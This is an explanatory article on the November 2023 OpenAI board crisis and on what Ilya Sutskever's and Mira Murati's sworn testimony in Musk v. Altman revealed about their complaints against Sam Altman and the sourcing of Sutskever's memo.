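# Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati from the 2023 OpenAI board crisis to Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

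## OpenAI in 2023 and the lawsuit that questioned its leaders under oath

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist and Mira Murati was chief technology officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Sutskever, a computer scientist, was also one of its founders. The six-day board crisis began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and made Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever voted for the dismissal. By 22 November the board had agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI in 2024. Sutskever founded the AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence, and Murati founded another, Thinking Machines Lab.

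Whether the two labs can be read as responses to the crisis depends on what their founders had concluded about OpenAI's leadership by the time they left. For a long time, neither founder said much about this in public. They have given their fullest accounts under oath, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI for his own reasons.

### A company under a charity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. By 2017 its founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, and OpenAI created one in 2019. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

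The board of directors still controlled the nonprofit charity, OpenAI, Inc., and through it a chain of companies. The last company in the chain was OpenAI Global, LLC, a "capped-profit" company in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Employees and other investors held their shares through a separate holding company. Investors could earn up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit.

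OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval. In an ordinary start-up, investors' shares carry votes, and the largest investors usually sit on the board. OpenAI's investors had bought a claim on the profits of a subsidiary, but had no vote over the charity that ran it, which had no shareholders. The directors could also act quickly, because bylaws dating from January 2016 let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without prior warning or a formal meeting. Microsoft had no board seat in November 2023 and learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did.

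This let the directors decide who held the job, but they could not stop employees from resigning or investors from taking their money and computing power elsewhere.

The arrangement ended in October 2025, when OpenAI formed OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside profit. The original nonprofit received 26 percent of the new company, and Microsoft received 27 percent.

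### Six directors, and one executive without a vote

OpenAI's board had six directors in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder who was its president and chaired the board. The three independent directors were Helen Toner, strategy director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora.

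Earlier in 2023 the board had nine members, but three resigned that year: the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman; Shivon Zilis, an executive close to Musk; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Nobody had replaced them by November, so a majority took four votes instead of five. Altman was very unlikely to vote for his own removal, and Brockman was close enough to Altman to resign within hours of it. The three independent directors therefore needed Sutskever's vote.

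Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer but not a director. She oversaw much of the work that turned the company's research into products, so she saw Altman's management up close. Her influence over the board came from what she told its members and from whether she would agree to lead the company when they asked.

Sutskever's work shifted in July 2023, when he began co-leading the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Developers correct a model largely by having people judge its answers, but this stops working once the answers concern matters those people can't follow. The team looked for methods that would still work then, even for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work.

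The deployment safety board dealt with more immediate dangers. This internal body reviewed risky OpenAI models before release. It was separate from the board of directors and had no say over who ran the company. One of the complaints against Altman concerned what he had told a colleague about whether a model needed the safety board's review.

### What Musk alleged

Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, founded OpenAI with Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others, and gave it $38 million over several years. Trial evidence reported in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) showed that the founders fell out in 2017 over how to raise the billions they thought they needed, and over whether Musk would have "unilateral control" of any for-profit company. Musk left the board in February 2018.

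Six years later, in February 2024, Musk sued in a California state court. He withdrew the suit one day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. On 5 August 2024 he filed a second suit, Musk v. Altman, in federal court.

Musk's central allegation was that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity, then moved the charity's staff and intellectual property into a business that enriched them and their investors. His legal claims were breach of charitable trust (using money given for a particular charitable purpose for something else) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to another). He accused Microsoft of helping. If he had won, the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed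 from their posts and the for-profit company dismantled.

In August 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed three of Musk's claims, two of them for civil racketeering, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). She had already put the antitrust claims on hold so that the rest could reach trial sooner. Days before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims, which left two of the original 26, by the count of Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), who covered the case for Bloomberg.

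OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. They also argued that he had supported a for-profit arm when he expected to run it, and that OpenAI had spent his money years before he sued. Before trial, Gonzalez Rogers had found the evidence about the terms of the donations unclear and had refused to dismiss the charitable trust claim, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports.

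None of this required anyone to establish why the board had dismissed Altman. But Musk's counsel cited the events of November 2023, and Microsoft's part in Altman's return, as further evidence that OpenAI's executives were dishonest and had stopped serving the charity's mission. The lawyers therefore had reason to question Sutskever about the case he had assembled against Altman, and Murati about her own complaints.

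### The trial and its outcome

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, with Musk as the first witness. Altman, Brockman, Zilis and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, also testified. TweakTown's *Elon Musk loses OpenAI trial* lists Murati and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the witnesses. The nine-person jury was advisory, so its verdict would not bind the judge.

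Gonzalez Rogers kept AI safety largely out of the trial. Each side accused the other of caring too little about it, and she repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence on the subject, Law360 reported. When jurors sent in questions about safety, she would not let the lawyers respond. The trial is therefore a better source on money, control and candour than on how dangerous anyone at OpenAI thought its models were, which makes it less useful for explaining Sutskever in particular.

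On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide, unanimously, that Musk had sued too late. The statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a claim, generally counted from when the person suing knew or should have known of the harm. According to The American Bazaar, the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 for the first count, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The earliest falls exactly three years before Musk filed in federal court. The jurors did not accept his claim that he had understood what was going on only in late 2022, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI.

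Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the finding as the court's own, Gold and Delouya reported for CNN, and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

Each side then overstated or understated the result. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told the Daily Journal that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and repeated that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The verdict form, reproduced by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They rejected Musk's account of when he learned of the alleged wrong, which is a finding of fact, so "technicality" understates the result. But they made no finding on whether the wrong took place. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and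 lost* explains that a limitations verdict settles when a court can hear a complaint and leaves open whether the complaint was right.

The verdict did not decide whether Altman had been honest with colleagues such as Sutskever and Murati. All three cut-off dates fall more than a year before the board crisis of November 2023, so the jurors could reach their answer without forming a view of the crisis. Even a verdict on the merits would have been about donations and charitable assets, with Altman's dealings with his staff as background.

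Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lawyers were preparing the appeal a week later, according to Swift (2026), *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. No appellate ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The antitrust claims that the judge had set aside remain unresolved. On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate them and everything else that lacked a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). A separate antitrust suit against OpenAI by two of Musk's companies, X Corp and SpaceXAI, also continues. *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reported that the two companies settled their claims against OpenAI's co-defendant,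 Apple, in September.

### How to weigh what came out

With no finding to lean on, a reader has to judge the evidence directly, and it comes in several grades.

A deposition is sworn questioning before trial, usually in a law office, with the parties' lawyers present and a court reporter recording every word. Lying in one is perjury, and parts of it may later go before a jury. The questions can range widely because the lawyers are still finding out what the witness knows, and the witness must normally answer even when a lawyer objects. Depositions therefore contain a lot of information, including much that the witness heard from other people. For that secondhand testimony, the oath guarantees only that the witness is honestly repeating what he or she heard.

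Live testimony is also sworn, but a judge controls it as it happens. The judge can exclude hearsay and whole topics, as Gonzalez Rogers did with AI safety, and the opposing lawyer can challenge an answer soon after, in front of the people who must decide whether to believe it. The resulting testimony is narrower and better tested. Neither form does much to correct faulty memories, and witnesses in 2025 and 2026 were recalling events two or more years old after reading a great deal about them in the press.

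Musk's clear interest in the case also matters. In 2023 he founded xAI, a for-profit competitor of OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury in their opening statement that he had sued to harm a rival (TIME, 2026). With the jury out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers remarked on the irony of Musk attacking a for-profit AI company while building one "in the exact space". Musk answered "Partly" when asked on the stand whether xAI had trained its own model on the outputs of OpenAI's.

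Musk's rivalry affected which questions Sutskever and Murati were asked, though it does not make their sworn testimony any less true. His lawyers had every reason to draw out the worst about Altman and little reason to ask what Altman had done well. The two witnesses were hardly Musk's allies, and Sutskever was among the founders who had refused him control of OpenAI. But they had interests of their own, because by the time they testified, each ran a lab that competes with OpenAI for researchers and money.

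A document from the time records what someone wrote then, so it doesn't depend on later memory. Brockman kept a journal in OpenAI's early years, and Musk's lawyer confronted him with an entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. For the board crisis, the most important such document is the 52-page memo on Altman's conduct that Sutskever sent to the independent directors in autumn 2023. It is excellent evidence of what Sutskever was telling the directors at that moment, but much weaker evidence that each episode happened as described, because he wrote it to persuade them and relied on others for events he had not witnessed.

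Anonymous press accounts supplied much of the public story for two years, but they are the weakest of these sources. The people quoted were not under oath or cross-examined, and a reader cannot tell what they stood to gain. Still, a careful reporter will have checked the accounts against one another, and they sometimes cover conversations that no witness has described on the record. They can also take a story in an odd direction, as when reports citing unnamed people in the week of the crisis tied the dismissal to an alleged research breakthrough called Q*, a project said to involve mathematics at the level of a schoolchild.

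## Sutskever's case against Altman before November 2023

Sutskever gave his deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. Steven Molo questioned him for Musk and Sarah Eddy for OpenAI, and his own lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected to many of both lawyers' questions. The plain-text copy of the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that circulates online has 27 of the more than 350 pages: 128 to 132, 166 to 169, 300 to 312 and 349 to 353. *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reports that the court unsealed partial depositions of Sutskever, Toner and others before the trial, so other pages may also be public.

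On pages 128 to 132, Molo asked Sutskever why he wrote the memo and how he sent it. Most of the examples from the memo come up on pages 304 to 309, where Eddy was questioning Sutskever on behalf of OpenAI, whose chief executive he had attacked. She had good reason to pick the entries he could least vouch for, and the 52-page memo may contain stronger ones that she did not raise.

### The request, the charge and the remedy

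Sutskever first raised his complaints about Altman with the independent directors in conversation, and they told him they were concerned. He testified that after some of these talks, either D'Angelo or all three directors together asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He thought the request had "most likely" come from D'Angelo but could not remember when.

Sutskever wrote on the first page that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He told Molo that the pages that followed were meant to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". He said he had been "pretty careful" in putting them together. Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati.

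Molo asked Sutskever whether he had wanted the directors to do anything about it. Sutskever said he wanted them to be aware of it and thought action was appropriate. When Molo asked what action, Sutskever said, "Termination."

He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in an email set to disappear. He worried that it would leak, though he could describe this only as a "generalized concern". He kept it from Altman because, Sutskever said, if Altman found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The secrecy makes sense if Sutskever was right about Altman, but it meant that Altman could not correct any mistakes in the memo before the directors relied on it.

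Sutskever confirmed the main points before the jury on 11 May 2026. He had written that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying, which was damaging trust and productivity at the company (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Associated Press, 2026). He also testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time" (*Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, Reuters, 2026), so their discussions began well before the directors asked him for evidence.

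### The memo on Brockman

Sutskever also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board. When Molo asked who still had a copy, Agnolucci objected repeatedly, and Sutskever eventually said that his lawyers had one. Molo protested that he had learned only that day that Sutskever had the memo. Agnolucci replied that Musk's side had known about it for some time and had never asked for it.

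The argument went to Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson, who in October 2025 ordered Sutskever to hand over the memo. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) describes the order but mistakenly names Brockman as the memo's author. Musk's lawyers then asked for contempt proceedings because Sutskever had not complied. Hixson declined because he had set no firm deadline, and gave Sutskever until 5 November to comply, Calcalist reported. On 31 October Judge Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order. She described the memo as one OpenAI's board had reviewed before firing Altman, according to MLex (2025).

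At the trial, Molo told the court that a memo by Sutskever criticised Brockman as a manager, and that Brockman lost his board seat shortly afterwards (Lopatto, 2026). He was probably referring to the memo discussed above. It means that Sutskever was complaining to the board about two of the people who ran OpenAI, so replacing the chief executive alone would have met only part of his complaint.

### Why he waited

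Eddy read Sutskever a sentence from a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, which said Sutskever had been waiting for a moment when the board's dynamics would allow it to replace Altman. Sutskever had not spoken to Hagey, but he said the sentence was correct, though he corrected another line in the article about how he had expected employees to react.

Sutskever explained that he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He said this came about through "a sequence of rapid departures", but he could not remember who had left or why. They must have been Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, because after they left, Sutskever and the three independent directors formed a majority.

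He did not say which of the departed directors he had counted as Altman's friends. Zilis testified that she and the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling them beforehand, according to the courtroom notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Yet after the dismissal she texted Altman that she cared about him as a person "first and foremost". Evidently, a director could be unhappy with how Altman treated the board and still not be certain to vote for his removal.

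Sutskever may have waited because, if he had brought the matter to the board and lost, Altman would have stayed in charge and known who had tried to remove him. Sutskever did not give this explanation himself, but it fits his stated fear of what Altman would do if he learned of the discussions.

Eddy asked Sutskever how long he had been "planning" to propose Altman's removal. He rejected the word because he had not thought removal was feasible until the board changed. When she asked how long he had been considering it, he answered, "At least a year."

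Reuters muddled this point in its coverage of the trial. It reported in its headline and opening sentence that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty, but in the next paragraph that he had been thinking about acting against Altman for at least a year before the vote.

The second version is right. It matches the deposition and Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), in which Sutskever "was thinking about concerns" for about a year. Gathering the evidence took less time, "months" according to a CNN report carried by Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Collecting evidence for the directors for a year would have meant starting around November 2022, before the resignations and when Sutskever thought removal was impossible. He also testified that the directors asked for screenshots only after he had discussed Altman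 with them. Some of the material may well be older than the request, since Murati could have kept messages for her own reasons.

If Sutskever was already considering Altman's removal by November 2022, he had doubts at least seven months before he began co-leading the Superalignment team and about a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, the model at the centre of one of the memo's best-known examples. Neither event can have started those doubts. He was estimating from memory two years later, but his estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the order of events.

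Sutskever's actions while he waited are also hard to reconcile with a careful plot. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported her leaving. So, weeks before the vote to dismiss Altman, Sutskever was prepared to see the board lose one of the few directors to whom he could take his complaint.

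### How he knew what he alleged

Eddy took him through the memo entry by entry and asked where each claim had come from. Again and again the answer was Murati.

Near the start, Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour: creating chaos, starting lots of projects and setting people against each other. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

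Sutskever had also written that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him so, and he did not ask Brockman about it. When Eddy asked why not, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me," and added that he had "fully believed" what Murati was telling him.

The entry with the clearest connection to AI safety concerned the deployment safety board. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought about a review of GPT-4 Turbo. All the screenshots in that entry came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had been for or against one. He said he had believed at the time that he knew Altman's position, but "in hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it".

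The entry could still be accurate. Altman could have misreported Kwon's opinion whether or not GPT-4 Turbo was eventually reviewed, so Sutskever's ignorance of the outcome does not settle whether he did. Screenshots are also better evidence than gossip, even though Murati chose which ones to pass on. One conversation with Kwon could have established whether Altman had described his view correctly.

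Another entry accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave him critical feedback. Sutskever attached her written review of Altman. He did not speak to Diane Yoon, a colleague who had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman and could have supported or contradicted Murati's account. The memo also included text messages between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever at first could not remember how he had obtained them, then said he thought they had come from Murati.

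Sutskever had more direct knowledge of two other episodes. In one, he said, Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever had heard Altman's statements to him firsthand, but he did not say how he had learned what Altman told Pachocki. Eddy asked whether he had perceived this as lying, but Agnolucci objected and Sutskever never answered. A manager who tells two people different things may be deceiving them, but he may also have changed his mind or be too eager to avoid an argument with either.

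The other episode was several years old. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever listed this under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other" and named himself as one of the people on the other side. He blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's terms. He told Eddy that he did not know the terms precisely, but his sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused outright. His account describes indecision, which supports the complaint about Altman's management much better than the complaint about lying. A companion example, in which Altman had supposedly set Amodei's sister Daniela against Murati, again came from Murati.

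The reliance on one person matters because Sutskever was alleging a pattern, in which many incidents together could justify dismissal even if no single one did. Ten incidents reported by one colleague are weaker evidence than ten reported by ten colleagues, because one person's grudge or misunderstanding could affect all ten accounts. Murati, the colleague Sutskever relied on, has since testified that Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth, Bloomberg reported. Her testimony makes the parts of the memo about her own dealings with Altman more credible than they were in 2023, but it does not support the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe, which were about events elsewhere.

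In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors might talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he named Peter Welinder as a witness. All three worked at OpenAI. He did not know whether anyone had contacted McGrew or Ryder, and as far as he knew, nobody had spoken to Welinder. He didn't recall discussing with the other directors whether to follow up with any of the people he had named. Contacting them would have risked Altman finding out, which could have justified leaving them alone, but Sutskever didn't give that reason. He told Eddy, for the second time, that it hadn't occurred to him.

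By 2025 Sutskever thought differently about this, and told Eddy he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He said second-hand knowledge could still be very useful, but he now saw it as "an invitation for further investigation". He also called the process before the removal "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters".

Sutskever was criticising the method, and there is little sign that he had dropped the conclusion. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view about GPT-4 Turbo, he said no. That answer covers only one episode, but at the trial seven months later he still described Altman's conduct as harmful to OpenAI.

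### Management and safety

Sutskever spent the second half of 2023 working on how to control superintelligence, but nearly all the examples Eddy raised from his case against Altman were about how Altman treated his executives rather than about dangerous models. Even the example involving the deployment safety board was about Altman's honesty. Sutskever did not tell Eddy that GPT-4 Turbo was unsafe, and he did not know whether it had skipped a review.

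Sutskever testified at the trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all subjects. The argument is that if senior staff can't trust what the chief executive tells them, they can't trust what he tells them about a safety review, and that this problem grows as the systems they are building become more powerful.

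Sutskever told three board members that he did not think Altman was the person who should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to an Atlantic article summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* The article was adapted from the book *Empire of AI* and based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. The remark fits what Sutskever later said under oath, though he did not use those words in the deposition pages that circulate online.

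If that was his view in 2023, he sounded more resigned two years later. He told Eddy that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing among such people will be a lot like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for someone people would describe as a saint to get there, but that it was still worth trying.

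### His stake in OpenAI

Sutskever told Molo that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that its value had risen since he left. Agnolucci would not let him say how much it was worth. Musk's lawyers argued that they were entitled to know the size of the stake because it might influence his testimony, and the court rejected Sutskever's argument that the details were private, according to The Logic's *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake*. Hixson ordered a second deposition on the subject.

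The value of Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was disclosed at the trial. It was about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion when he testified in May 2026, Reuters reported. In his first deposition, he had said that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, since he did not know who else would be.

Sutskever's $7 billion stake in OpenAI gave him a strong reason to want the company to do well. His criticism of Altman could only hurt OpenAI in front of the jury, so the stake is no reason to suspect that he exaggerated it. If anything, the stake makes the criticism more credible, although his position as head of a competing lab makes it less so. The stake is a better reason for caution about testimony that helped OpenAI. For example, he told the jury that there was never a promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which supported the company's main defence against Musk.

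### The directors' own reasons

Toner gave her account in a recorded deposition that the court played to the jury in May 2026. She testified that the starting point was when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns about Altman. Sutskever told Eddy that before he and Toner discussed Altman's management, he had dealt with her "not too frequently" in 2023, and that he did not deal with McCauley often either.

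Toner said that no single cause had led to the dismissal. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", which covered Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. The complaint about honesty closely resembles Sutskever's charge, while the complaint about oversight was the directors' own, since they were the ones overseeing Altman.

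Toner found out about ChatGPT, OpenAI's most important product, from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and colleagues recorded that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". The experience led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board do its job. Zilis's complaint about the same launch supports Toner's account, and is especially useful because Zilis had left the board before the crisis and had no part in the decision to dismiss Altman.

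The directors had watched Altman leave them uninformed for at least a year, so they did not depend entirely on Sutskever's memo or, through it, on Murati. Sutskever, a co-founder, described the company from the inside, and his account matched what they had seen from outside, which made the two sets of complaints more persuasive together than either was alone. But the match may also have made the directors less inclined to check his examples, because the examples fit their own experience of Altman.

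### Altman's answer

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, the day after Sutskever. Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. According to Bloomberg, Molo put it to him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, and Altman answered that he had heard people say that. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

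Altman was a little more specific about the directors. He said there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board." This denies intent but leaves open whether he kept the directors uninformed, as Toner and Zilis both described. A board is badly placed to oversee a company if its chief executive keeps it uninformed for any reason.

Altman also said that he was not aware of some of the specific accusations. That would have been understandable in November 2023, because Sutskever had been careful to keep the memo from him. By May 2026, though, Sutskever's testimony about the memo had been public for months. The reports of Altman's testimony contain no reply to the individual episodes, such as what he had told Murati about Kwon's opinion, or what he had told Sutskever and Pachocki about how the company would be run.

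## Murati's complaints about Altman and her part in the case

Much of Sutskever's case against Altman came from Murati, and the jury heard her own account on 6 May 2026, five days before his. She was not in the courtroom. The lawyers played part of a video deposition, so nobody could ask her follow-up questions in front of the jurors. Her answers reached the public through reporters who watched the video, and their quotations agree in substance but differ slightly in wording, so her exact words are uncertain. Bensinger and Babu (2026), writing for Reuters, report that she worried Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". The Business Insider report copied in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives the last phrase as "a completely different thing".

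### The safety review

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No."

According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she based that answer on her own check. After speaking to Altman, she went to Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now chief strategy officer. She found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", and called this "misalignment" between the two men. By her account, she then made sure the model went through the safety board, to be safe.

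Press reports of her testimony do not name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, since that was the model in the Sutskever memo's entry about Kwon and the safety board. The New Yorker had also identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

It is somewhat unclear whether the review took place. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi summarised Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal article and referred to a "decision not to go through the safety board". Murati's testimony is better evidence because she was describing something she did. The two accounts could also both be true, if Altman made that decision first and Murati then overrode it.

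Whether Altman lied is harder to settle. Murati compared what he told her with what Kwon told her, and none of the trial reports mentions her witnessing the conversation between the two men. Altman might have misunderstood Kwon, or reported a tentative opinion as a firm one. Zvi wrote that the company's head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to the legal department, which makes an innocent explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

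OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy hinted at another possible defence when she asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time. Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title. If somebody else was running the legal department by then, Altman could have been passing on that person's advice, and Kwon's disagreement would prove less. Eddy also asked whether Kwon had been "disturbed" by his discussions with Altman. Sutskever said Murati had told him this and he believed it.

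Those questions are the closest thing to an answer from OpenAI. Lopatto and Field (2026) wrote in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that Altman seemed confused and hurt when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo raised Murati's testimony with him on 12 May. Altman gave only his general assurance that he was honest.

The independent directors had a separate reason to find Murati's account credible. According to Zvi's summary, Altman had told the board that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner found that it had approved only one. If so, the directors already knew, independently of Murati, that Altman had given them a wrong account of a safety review.

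### Her complaints about his management

During Murati's testimony, a lawyer asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she thought Altman was candid, truthful and honest with her. After what the New York Times reporter Mike Isaac called a "very long pause", she said, "not always". She answered yes when asked whether he had undermined her as chief technology officer and whether he had pitted executives against one another. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reproduced Isaac's notes of the exchange.

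The lawyer's questions closely followed the opening charge of the Sutskever memo. Murati agreed with each part, but the wording was the lawyer's, so the match between her testimony and the memo is weak evidence.

In her own account, Murati sounded more like an exasperated deputy. She said Altman told people what they wanted to hear and put off or avoided decisions on controversial subjects. Robertson and colleagues noted that, according to Murati, these problems persisted after he returned to the company. Someone who tells each colleague what that colleague wants to hear will eventually contradict himself and set them at odds. That could explain much of the "pitting" without any scheme, though it would not explain a false statement about legal advice.

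Murati said her concern was "about Sam creating chaos", according to a fuller quotation in Business Insider, and Reuters also attributed the chaos to Altman. Bloomberg reported that she recalled Musk "creating chaos" among top executives, which appears to be a mistake. She had used the word "chaos" about Altman's management in writing in 2022, more than four years after Musk left OpenAI's board.

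Murati also said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and not about safety. She said she had a hard job in a complicated organisation and was asking Altman to "lead with clarity, and not undermine my ability to do my job". The safety review episode is consistent with this, because a chief executive who misreports legal advice makes that job harder regardless of the model's capabilities. In the testimony reported from the trial, Murati did not go as far as Sutskever, who thought Altman's conduct put safe AGI at risk.

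### What she told Altman

Murati listed her complaints about Altman in a document dated 30 September 2022, more than a year before the board crisis and two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She apparently gave the document to Altman himself. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes from it at length.

Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was producing "chaos and churn". She said the company talked about focus but tried to do everything quickly, because pressure from above kept changing its priorities and moving people around. She thought Altman and the executive team disagreed about the importance of the applied AI team. She also objected to the way OpenAI pursued revenue. Its most-cited goal was to bring in $100 million, and by her account, Altman's position was that it didn't matter how the company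 did so.

Some of Murati's complaints were personal. She wanted to hear from Altman himself when he was unhappy with something, and she told him that letting her find out from others undermined the company's leadership. She also said he often gave her messages that seemed to conflict, telling her that an area or a person was failing but also that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong.

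Murati does not accuse Altman of lying in any of the quoted passages. She also proposed remedies, which someone trying to remove a chief executive would have little reason to do. She suggested that Altman "get informed", propose changes through official channels, and "go directly to Mira" when in doubt. That last suggestion would have sent more of the company's business through her, so she had something to gain from it, but it would have made sense only if Altman was still running OpenAI.

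Murati may have complained to Altman in writing at least twice, the second time to the board as well. The New Yorker placed her memos to Altman and the board soon after the disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo, which would mean the autumn of 2023. The document shown at trial was written a year earlier, so it can't be one of those memos unless the magazine had the order wrong.

Relations had worsened by then, if Hagey's reporting is right. In Zvi's summary, Murati objected that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with Murati, until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. This is probably the "subtle retaliation" in the Sutskever memo, which also places a third person, Diane Yoon, at their meetings. Hagey's account relies largely on unnamed sources, and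 Murati's reported testimony does not cover it. If accurate, it would help explain why so much of her evidence reached the independent directors through Sutskever.

### What she gave Sutskever and the directors

Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, including those about the safety review and her own written review of Altman. Sutskever thought she had also supplied the screenshots of Altman's texts with Brockman. Hagey reported that the memo's screenshots came largely from Murati's account on Slack, the company's messaging system.

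When Eddy asked whether he had shown Murati the finished memo, Sutskever said it was "possible and likely", though he had no definite recollection. He had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it. If he did show it to her, she knew he was accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and had the chance to object to how he was using her material.

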